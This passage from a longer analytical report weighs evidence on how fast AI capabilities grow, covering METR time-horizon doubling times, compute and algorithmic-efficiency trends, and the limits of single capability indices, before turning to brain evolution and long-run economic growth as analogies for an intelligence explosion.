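The estimated doubling time depends on which years and tasks are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the original set of 170 tasks with an enlarged set of 228.

| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days (interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
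| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which means tenfold growth in a year. That is much faster than the long-run trend but slower than the 89-day doubling METR reported in January.

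Some of the change in the trend comes from the tasks. When METR enlarged the collection, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend.

Doubling the time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold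 gains.

This could have produced a false acceleration if the leading models had crossed the easy stretch recently, but they crossed it earlier. On METR's newer estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, doubling every 5.7 months. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months, on the stretch where Fithian finds progress harder. So the speed-up looks real, although the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If the true figure is 170, the later doublings took six months each and there was no speed-up.

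Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the estimated doubling time less than they affect the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

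The data are weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the enlarged collection that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five. In March 2026 Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do almost everything in the collection. It spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. METR has since added much longer tasks, and by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

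### Other tasks, other rates

METR also applied its method to other fields in 2025. On mathematics contests, science questions and programming, leading models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, which doubled every two to six months. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons grew at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a doubling time of four months, screen work is about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

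A single doubling time is compatible with lags like the one for screen work, but not with differences in rate, which appear even within one model. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer questions without first writing out their reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 then have a horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, though it relies on a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans, not on measured times.

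Epoch AI looked for a change of pace on several measures and found acceleration on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. A version of WeirdML in which models had no external tools showed no acceleration, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed.

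### How fast are the inputs growing?

Computing power and better algorithms drive much of this progress, and their doubling times differ too. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by only about 30% a year, a doubling every two years and eight months. Roughly five-sixths of the growth in training compute, counted in doublings, therefore came from companies spending more and training for longer. That part of the trend can last only as long as budgets keep growing more than threefold a year.

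The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is much less certain, and existing estimates differ by about a factor of ten. Tadepalli finds that this disagreement contributes more to the uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion than all other inputs combined.

*On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces much of the disagreement to model size. An earlier study attributed a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to algorithms, which is a doubling every nine months. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they did not test contributed less than another tenfold gain. The combined gain is therefore less than 100-fold, which implies a doubling time of at least 20 months.

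Most of the missing gain came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needs less compute to reach the same accuracy, and the saving grows with scale. Extrapolating to the size of leading models brought the total gain to 6,930-fold, or one doubling every ten months. So the same algorithmic advances produced faster progress for a company training very large models than for someone training small ones.

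The disagreement about efficiency matters less for past growth in effective compute than for growth with compute fixed. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth rates add. If training compute doubles every 5.5 months and efficiency doubles every 8 months, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months. If efficiency instead doubles every 20 months, effective compute doubles every 4.3 months. With compute fixed, only efficiency can grow, so the doubling time is 8 or 20 months, depending on the estimate. The scale-dependent gains might not continue in that case, since companies obtained them by training ever larger models.

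### Can one index stand for all of this?

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) makes the best case for a single measure. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The method gives each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise around that difficulty:

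predicted score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. A chain of these links lets it compare models from 2023 and 2026 that have no test in common. The index doesn't assume that progress follows any particular curve, so it can show an acceleration as well as a steady trend.

One dimension fits the scores fairly well, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at programming and science. But Epoch AI found a second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models stood out for being better at working as agents, and weaker at mathematics and vision, than their overall level suggested. The fit is also good partly because the models were released over several years. Any two abilities that both improve over that period will be correlated across those models, even if they improve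 for different reasons and later diverge.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses such an index to estimate how fast the company was progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If steady growth on the index had previously meant that some ability doubled every four months, the new doubling time would be about two months, with a range of 1.3 to 3.1 months. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

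### Work that a computer can't check

Benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, so an index built from them has the same bias. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks and Fable scored 17 points higher. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

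METR's November update also included open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

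A growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks would mean that AI is improving on them at different rates. If the gap were constant, it would be another lag, like the one for screen work, and the trend on checkable tasks would still forecast open-ended work after a delay. Tests from a single month can't show whether the gap is growing, and METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

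In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between AI's time horizons on benchmarks and in real work is widening. For September 2026, Naam converts the leading score on Epoch's index into a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work implies a horizon of 12 minutes, and Google's implies 9 minutes, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

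Naam compares an extrapolated horizon with measured ones, and four months is a short time to establish a growth rate. Impossible tasks are another problem, as Naam's critics have pointed out. If more than a fifth of the jobs people give an AI can't be done as described, no model can reach 80% success at any task length. Still, the comparison uses ordinary work, which a forecast of takeoff needs, and it gives no evidence that METR's doubling time applies unchanged to that work.

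### Does a longer horizon mean proportionally more capability?

Even perfect measurements would leave open what to count. Take a chess program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 60 Elo points a year. On the Elo scale, 120 points double the odds of winning, as Ord's account of the scale as a logarithm of strength implies. Ignoring draws, this is its record:

| Year | Rating advantage | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
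|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The same progress is linear when measured by Elo rating, exponential when measured by the odds of winning, and slowing when measured by the share of games won. Only the odds have a constant doubling time. Epoch's index uses the same kind of curve as Elo, so a doubling of its score has no special meaning.

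Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, "improving exponentially" describes growth in the chosen measure, not necessarily in capability itself.

It is easy to treat growth in a measure as growth in capability, as O'Neill and colleagues do in a paper mainly about economics. From a seven-month doubling in the length of tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, they conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". On this reasoning, six years of the trend would make systems more than 1,000 times as capable, and by 2030 they would be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

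The arithmetic is right for task length. Doubling every seven months is 3.3-fold growth a year and about 1,250-fold growth in six years. But "three times more capable" follows only if capability is proportional to task length. Fithian's finding contradicts that for AI difficulty, because a tenfold increase in length can bring a small or a large increase in difficulty. Other measures would grow much less over the same six years. Performance on answers without written reasoning doubles yearly, so it would improve 64-fold. Self-driving, at 0.6 doublings a year, would improve 12-fold.

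O'Neill and colleagues used data that end in 2025, and the doubling time has also shortened since then. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, task length would double 20 times in six years, growing a millionfold instead of a thousandfold. A defensible version of their claim would be that the length of software tasks that leading models can complete grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end.

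### When a horizon goes to infinity

Ord compares time horizons to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. A perfectly reliable system would have an infinite time between failures without being infinitely intelligent.

For example, an AI with a 1% chance per hour of making a fatal mistake completes a 69-hour task about half the time. If engineers reduce the hourly risk linearly to zero over two years, the horizon doubles after one year, again after six more months, and again after three more, and becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's series. Over the same two years, the success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 99% to 100%.

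Ord borrows a distinction from physics between coordinate singularities, which come from the way people measure something and disappear on another scale, and essential singularities, which remain. An infinite METR horizon would be a coordinate singularity. The AI could do the benchmark's sort of task at any length without failing, yet might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience. Another system could be far more capable, solving harder problems with much less compute.

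Switching between a measure and its logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. Taking the logarithm can remove super-exponential growth, however, since the logarithm of a super-exponential quantity may grow more slowly than an exponential. The choice of measure does determine whether there can be a singularity when one measure can go to infinity while the other has a ceiling, as with time between failures and reliability.

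### How soon could an observer detect acceleration?

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell steady exponential growth from accelerating growth. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady exponential growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, while under accelerating growth, each improvement raises that rate. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and exactly how strong any acceleration would be, and accepts at most a 5% chance of mistaking either kind of growth for the other.

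In this illustration, the initial doubling time is 4.5 months and returns to research are about 1.39. If progress were smooth, each doubling would take 24% less time than the last, and capability would become infinite after nearly 17 months. The table shows when the observer could tell whether growth is accelerating.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Growth by then | Average wait | Average time left before infinity |
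|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

Acceleration can be detected earlier when progress comes in small improvements, because the evidence for it grows with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement is an eighth as large, an observer needs only four times as many, and so can tell whether progress is accelerating after half as many doublings. If progress comes in a few large jumps, the acceleration becomes clear only when it is nearly over.

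Real observers have much less information, because they see only occasional model releases and noisy test scores. METR's January re-estimate covered just 14 models. Observers also don't know the starting rate, and Li and colleagues calculate that this would probably raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect. The months in the table come from chosen parameters and are not a forecast.

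Detecting acceleration would not show that growth will reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that the time a smooth process takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends at every level, including levels nobody has reached. Growth can speed up or slow down beyond the observed range, however fast it has been so far.

Two growth laws can also look nearly identical at first. If one process's growth rate rises by 30% of its original value with each doubling, and another's is multiplied by 1.31 each time, only the second process becomes infinite in a finite time. Yet their growth rates differ by less than 1% after one doubling and by 18% after three, which is about as large as the uncertainty in METR's doubling time since 2023. Ord therefore suggests examining more than the curve, including whether the returns to each improvement are rising or falling and how far companies can still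 shorten the time between generations of AI.

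## What does the evolution of brains show about rates of progress?

Measurements of AI cover only a few years. The evolution of the human brain took millions, and it is the only process known to have raised intelligence to the human level without a designer. Yudkowsky has long treated it as evidence that AI could improve very quickly. *Why AI may not foom* quotes an early version of the argument, which has three premises:

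1. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and our prefrontal cortex about six times.
2. Human abilities exceed a chimpanzee's by far more than that.
3. Natural selection for better brains was roughly constant, and no intelligent designer helped it along.

Yudkowsky concluded that returns to the search for better brain designs did not diminish, at least up to the human level, and probably increased a little.

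### From steady selection to accelerating AI

Yudkowsky applies this argument to AI through a step he calls "folding in". Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as apes got cleverer, but a cleverer AI would be better at designing AI. So he assumes that each improvement is as hard to find as it was for evolution, but that the search speeds up as the AI becomes more capable.

Maxwell's rule for tiers of improvements implies that an AI's doubling time stays constant only if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Suppose that each doubling of ability took evolution the same amount of time. If selection was constant, each doubling took the same amount of work, so an AI's doublings would get shorter. But if selection for intelligence was growing stronger, later doublings took more work than earlier ones. The table shows the consequences for an AI whose first doubling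 takes ten years.

| Strength of selection from one doubling to the next | Work needed for each doubling | Doubling times once AI does the research, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same | 10, 5, 2.5, … |
| Twice as strong each time | Twice the last | 10, 10, 10, … |
| Four times as strong each time | Four times the last | 10, 20, 40, … |

The same fossils could therefore support an explosion, a single doubling time or a slowdown, depending on the third premise.

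In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky judged that intelligence had risen in proportion to cumulative selection, or moderately faster. Strict proportion is the table's middle row, because raising intelligence from one unit to two takes one unit of selection, and raising it from two to four takes two. Returns to research, r, are then exactly 1, and the doubling time is constant. Yudkowsky expected a very fast takeoff in either case, but under strict proportion that would require a short first doubling, and the shape of the evolutionary curve does not establish that the first doubling would be short.

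### How much larger is the brain?

The first premise is the best supported. Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years* puts the human brain at more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky puts it at about four times.

The brain size to expect for a given body mass is less certain. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, brain size in mammals rises with roughly the ¾ power of body mass. But in the article's own example, a muskrat weighs 38 times as much as a mouse and has a brain eight times as large, which implies a power of about 0.57. If we scale up from a 5-kilogram monkey to a 60-kilogram person, the first power gives an expected brain 1.6 times as large as the second does. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, examined 4,679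 animal species and found that the relationship is curved, so no single power is right for all of them.

A factor of 1.6 hardly matters here, because Yudkowsky uses the premise mainly against the claim that each further step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. If that claim were true, the step from ape to human might have required a brain a hundred times as large. It actually required a brain about four times as large and several million years of improvements to its wiring.

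Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the human body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, descendants would keep the saving and evolve smaller brains. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is good evidence that returns had not collapsed while brains were growing, but it doesn't show how large they were. The growth also did not continue to the present. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) notes that human brains have shrunk since the end of the last ice age.

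### How much of the gap is culture?

That decline is a problem for the second premise. Farming, writing and spaceflight arrived after brains had stopped growing, so the most spectacular differences between people and chimpanzees can't come from recent gains in brain size. Maxwell makes a similar point about education, arguing that hunter-gatherers do not produce designs a thousand times as impressive as a chimpanzee's and that some may be unable to count, while attempts to educate apes have had interesting results.

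Yudkowsky takes the objection further than Maxwell does. Language lets thinking accumulate across people and centuries. If gaining language was a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, AI can't gain from crossing it again. One reply is that individual ability still matters, since chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Another is that people may be only just over the threshold, since AI systems could copy skills directly. Yudkowsky counters that going from no sharing to 1% sharing might multiply a civilisation's output far more than going from 1% to 99%.

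Yudkowsky's position after this exchange is modest. He accepts that humans have crossed some one-time thresholds, doubts that such a young species has crossed them all, and concedes that growth records can hardly settle the matter. The argument still needs a figure for the returns to better brains, which can't be measured because nobody knows how much ability the better brains produced by themselves.

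Stone tools are the nearest thing to a long record of ability, and different measures of them improved at different rates. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the length of cutting edge per unit weight of stone rose sharply from the earliest industries to the Middle Palaeolithic, then levelled off. The number of steps in making a tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, then began to rise. The greatest distance people moved stone grew roughly a hundredfold. A forecaster half a million years ago would have found a different trend depending on which of the three they used to measure progress.

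### Was selection constant?

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer held that selection for intelligence had been constant. The more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their competition with one another depended on who had the better brain. This shifts the conclusion towards the lower rows of the table, where doubling times are constant or lengthen.

The main defence is that evolution stops working when the benefits of single mutations become too small. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N, then

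chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

time to spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to every individual, and doing so takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 220,000 years. If each improvement to the brain had brought a smaller benefit than the last, brain evolution would have slowed almost to a halt. Yudkowsky infers from the absence of such a slowdown that the benefits did not keep shrinking.

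However, the formulas measure advantages in offspring, while the argument depends on returns in intelligence. When rivals compete closely, a tiny advantage in intelligence can bring a large advantage in offspring. Yudkowsky grants this for sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer. So returns in intelligence could have been shrinking while stronger competition kept the mutations spreading.

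Yudkowsky also asks why only one species dominates through intelligence. He argues that if each step had been harder than the last, slower starters should have caught up, much as many species have evolved good poisons and none has pulled far ahead. But several smaller-brained relatives lived alongside our ancestors and died out, which partly explains the gap between us and chimpanzees.

A newer model raises a different doubt about the third premise. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains expand because brain size is genetically linked to ovarian follicles that mature late in development. The link arises when individuals face a challenging environment and, it seems, have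 a culture that accumulates. The model could match the sizes without describing what actually happened. But if it is even roughly right, we can't infer how much selection there was for intelligence from how fast brains expanded.

### One improving factor or several?

In the main reply, Maxwell questions what evolution was improving rather than the three premises. If intelligence comes from several factors multiplied together, as *Why AI may not foom* suggests, evolution could have improved brain volume, wiring and the habit of thinking things through as well as mental algorithms. Growth rates add when factors multiply, so six factors that each double every 12 million years give a product that doubles every two million years. An AI that can rewrite only its software can improve just one of the six, so at evolution's pace its intelligence would take 12 million years to double.

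The calculation assumes that all six factors contributed equally, but Yudkowsky thinks algorithms contributed most. Simple changes, such as a larger organ, can evolve quickly under strong selection. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, human evolution should have taken much less time than it did. If algorithms instead doubled every 2.4 million years and everything else combined doubled every 12 million, the product would still double every two million years, but algorithms alone would take only a fifth longer to double.

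Skulls preserve the volume of a brain but very little of its wiring, so fossils can't show which of these two cases is right. The reply also applies only to an AI confined to its existing hardware, as Maxwell intended. Yudkowsky expects an AI to rent or otherwise obtain more computers, and more hardware makes each software improvement more valuable.

### Growth within species and between them

Researchers can at least measure how fast skulls grew. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) did this with 94 fossils from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. They compared six descriptions of the overall trend, and gradual growth by a steady percentage fitted best by far.

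They then asked what produced that trend. Average brain size can rise even if no species changes. If three species have brains of 400, 500 and 600 cubic centimetres, the average is 500, and it rises to 550 when the smallest-brained species dies out. Du and colleagues attributed 88% of the total increase to growth within lineages when they sorted the fossils into few species, and 64% when they sorted them into many. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones disappearing. Although the overall trend was smooth, its causes changed over time. For instance, growth within lineages dominated between 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago, and species turnover mattered more in the next 300,000 years.

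Du and colleagues also tested the idea of constant selection. If selection acted steadily at the strength typical of living populations, it would make brains 1.2 times as large every 300,000 years, a doubling time of about 1.1 million years. Growth within lineages was slower than this in every period but one. Selection half as strong would match the average rate, but field studies can't distinguish selection that weak from none. They therefore proposed that bursts of selection alternated with long pauses or random drift, too quickly for the fossils to show.

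Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used a larger sample of 285 skull capacities and 431 body mass estimates. Because 184 of the skulls had no matching body, they drew plausible body masses at random and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different values and family trees. Once they allowed for body size, brains grew over time within species, and there was no separate trend from one species to the next. The rate of growth differed between species and tended to be higher in more recent ones, with a correlation of 0.74.

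So the two teams agree that most of the growth happened within species but differ on whether turnover added anything. Neither supports one constant pressure. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found accelerating growth, and like Püschel and colleagues they consider it consistent with positive feedback. Larger brains may have led to richer culture or social life, which then made larger brains even more advantageous.

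That explanation would support Yudkowsky's conclusion less than it seems to. Folding in starts from evolution as a process without feedback, then adds the feedback that AI would have. If earlier changes in brains were already speeding up later ones, part of the acceleration came from feedback, and using the whole curve as a baseline counts that part twice.

### Rates that depend on the interval

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls spanning 3.19 million years. A single trend line through them rises by 0.416 natural-log units per million years, a rate at which brain size doubles every 1.7 million years.

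Gingerich then calculated the rate between every pair of dates in the series, which gave 4,747 rates. Change appeared faster over shorter intervals. The table converts the typical rates into the doubling times they would imply if change had continued in one direction.

| Interval | Rate, in standard deviations per generation | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One generation (extrapolated) | 0.15 | 1,100 years |
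| 100 generations (2,500 years) | 0.006 | 30,000 years |
| 1,000 generations (25,000 years) | 0.001 | 160,000 years |
| 10,000 generations (250,000 years) | 0.0002 | 800,000 years |
| Whole series (trend line) | 0.0001 | 1.7 million years |

One standard deviation is about 10% of brain size, so the first row means a change of 1.5% from parents to children, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. These changes don't accumulate, because most of them reverse. A rate is the net change divided by the time, and more ups and downs cancel over a longer interval. Under a steady trend, the rate would be the same over any interval. In a random walk, the net distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundredfold longer interval gives a tenfold lower rate. In a series that fluctuates around a fixed value, it gives a hundredfold lower rate. For hominin brains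 the rate falls about 27-fold, between the last two cases. Some of the short-term movement is also noise from small samples and from dates that may be wrong by 100,000 years.

To reduce that noise, Gingerich averaged the skulls in steps of 100,000 years and found four phases. Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, levelled off until about 0.7 million, and then grew until the end of the ice age. If all of the growth happened in the two growth phases, which lasted 1.2 million years in total, brain size doubled about every 620,000 years during them. The doubling time of 1.7 million years is correct as an average over the whole period, but it doesn't match the rate in any of the four phases.

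The phases depend on the time step used for averaging. The growth phases look like random change with 50,000-year steps, while the pauses look like random change with 200,000-year steps. Du and colleagues preferred gradual growth, but none of their six descriptions allowed for more than one change of pattern, so they could not have found four phases. They also included small-brained side branches that Gingerich left out. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* attributes the appeal of the gradual picture to an old belief that humans evolved as a single, slowly changing lineage.

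For AI, the practical danger is comparing rates measured over very different lengths of time. A doubling time measured over months differs from one averaged over three million years partly because the processes differ and partly because long averages hide pauses and reversals. This bias is smaller for a series that rises steadily, as AI time horizons have so far.

### From natural selection to engineering

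Brain size grew 3.8-fold along Gingerich's trend line, which is slightly less than two doublings. With so few doublings, even a perfect fossil record would not let us tell a constant doubling time from a moderately shrinking one.

The hominin lineage is also exceptional. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 traits in 53 fossil lineages, in which sustained change in one direction best described only 5% of cases, or 13% with more sensitive methods. We study hominin brains because this lineage led to us. Yudkowsky considers a related worry, that evolving intelligence might be extremely hard and we see only the planet where it worked. If many burglars each have five hours to open five difficult locks, the few who succeed will have spent about equally long on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, any very hard steps in our past should be spread over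 the whole history of life. A hidden barrier between apes and humans is therefore improbable, because it would have to fall within the last few million years. We can't tell from this whether returns in that period were rising or falling.

Engineers can also plan ahead, which natural selection can't. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should therefore find each step at least as easy as evolution did. If AI with the abilities of *Homo erectus* took 80 years to build, it would be astonishing if human-level AI took another 90, since evolution got from *Homo erectus* to modern humans in a small fraction of the time it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. As Yudkowsky recognises, though, every step could be easier for engineers and the relative difficulty of the steps could still differ. AI has also not passed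 through the stages that apes did. Its time horizons have been far longer on programming than on operating a computer screen, and no step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans resembles that gap.

The evolutionary record is therefore evidence against one strongly pessimistic view, that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, but it doesn't show whether r is above or below 1. It is even less useful for predicting dates, because nobody knows how many years of AI research equal a million years of natural selection. So we can't use fossils to estimate how long AI's first doubling will take, and without that estimate we couldn't forecast dates even if we knew the pattern of later doublings.

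## What does human economic history show about a single growth law?

Fossil skulls show fewer than two doublings of brain size, while world output has doubled about 26 times in the last two million years. The time output takes to double has fallen from more than 200,000 years to about 20. Economists disagree about which curve best describes this growth. Some fit a series of exponentials, each with its own doubling time, while others fit a single law under which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

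### A series of exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) used a few exponential "growth modes" to describe 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, and tried two ways of combining the modes.

| Mode | Doubling time if the modes simply add | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
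| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum of three modes allows, so Hanson had to add a fourth, with a 58-year doubling time, that matches no obvious era. The preferred fit drops this extra mode and combines each old mode with the new one like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes, and a sets how abruptly one replaces the other. When a is 1, the two modes are added together. A higher a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a.

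Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. On those figures, farming's weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to do the same, nearly 70 of its doubling times, and reaches one half only in 2020. Hanson attributes this difference to farming competing with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. The slow switch to industry also explains why its fitted doubling time is 6.3 years, when the economy was actually doubling about every 15.

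Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If a new mode brought another jump of that size, output would double every one to two weeks. Combining the modes as a plain sum gives a far wider range, from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's published forecasts changed with the method. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) forecast a doubling time between one month and four years, and a later version of the longer paper forecast one "measured in days, not years". A forecast that depends this much on how the modes are combined is weak evidence for any particular number, especially since it rests on only two past jumps in economic growth and an earlier one from the growth of animal brains.

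The timing of the next growth mode is even less certain. In the preferred fit, output grew by a factor of a few hundred under hunting, and again under farming, before the next mode took over. Output has already grown by more than that under industry, so by this rule the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

On Hanson's account, a new growth mode should be visible on a small scale, already growing at its own fast rate, long before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But most fast-growing activities never come to dominate the economy, because they slow down once its size limits them. We can't tell from the rapid growth of AI training compute alone whether AI is a new mode or another activity that will slow down.

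### One accelerating law

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that ideas can be shared without being used up, so a larger population finds more ideas and everyone benefits from each one. The second is that, for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. Kremer combined these into a law under which the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment.

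Kremer also tested the mechanism by comparing societies that had no contact through which technology could spread. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence than a good fit to total world population, since many mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Taken literally, such laws predict infinite growth by a finite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

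Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a version that allows for luck:

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

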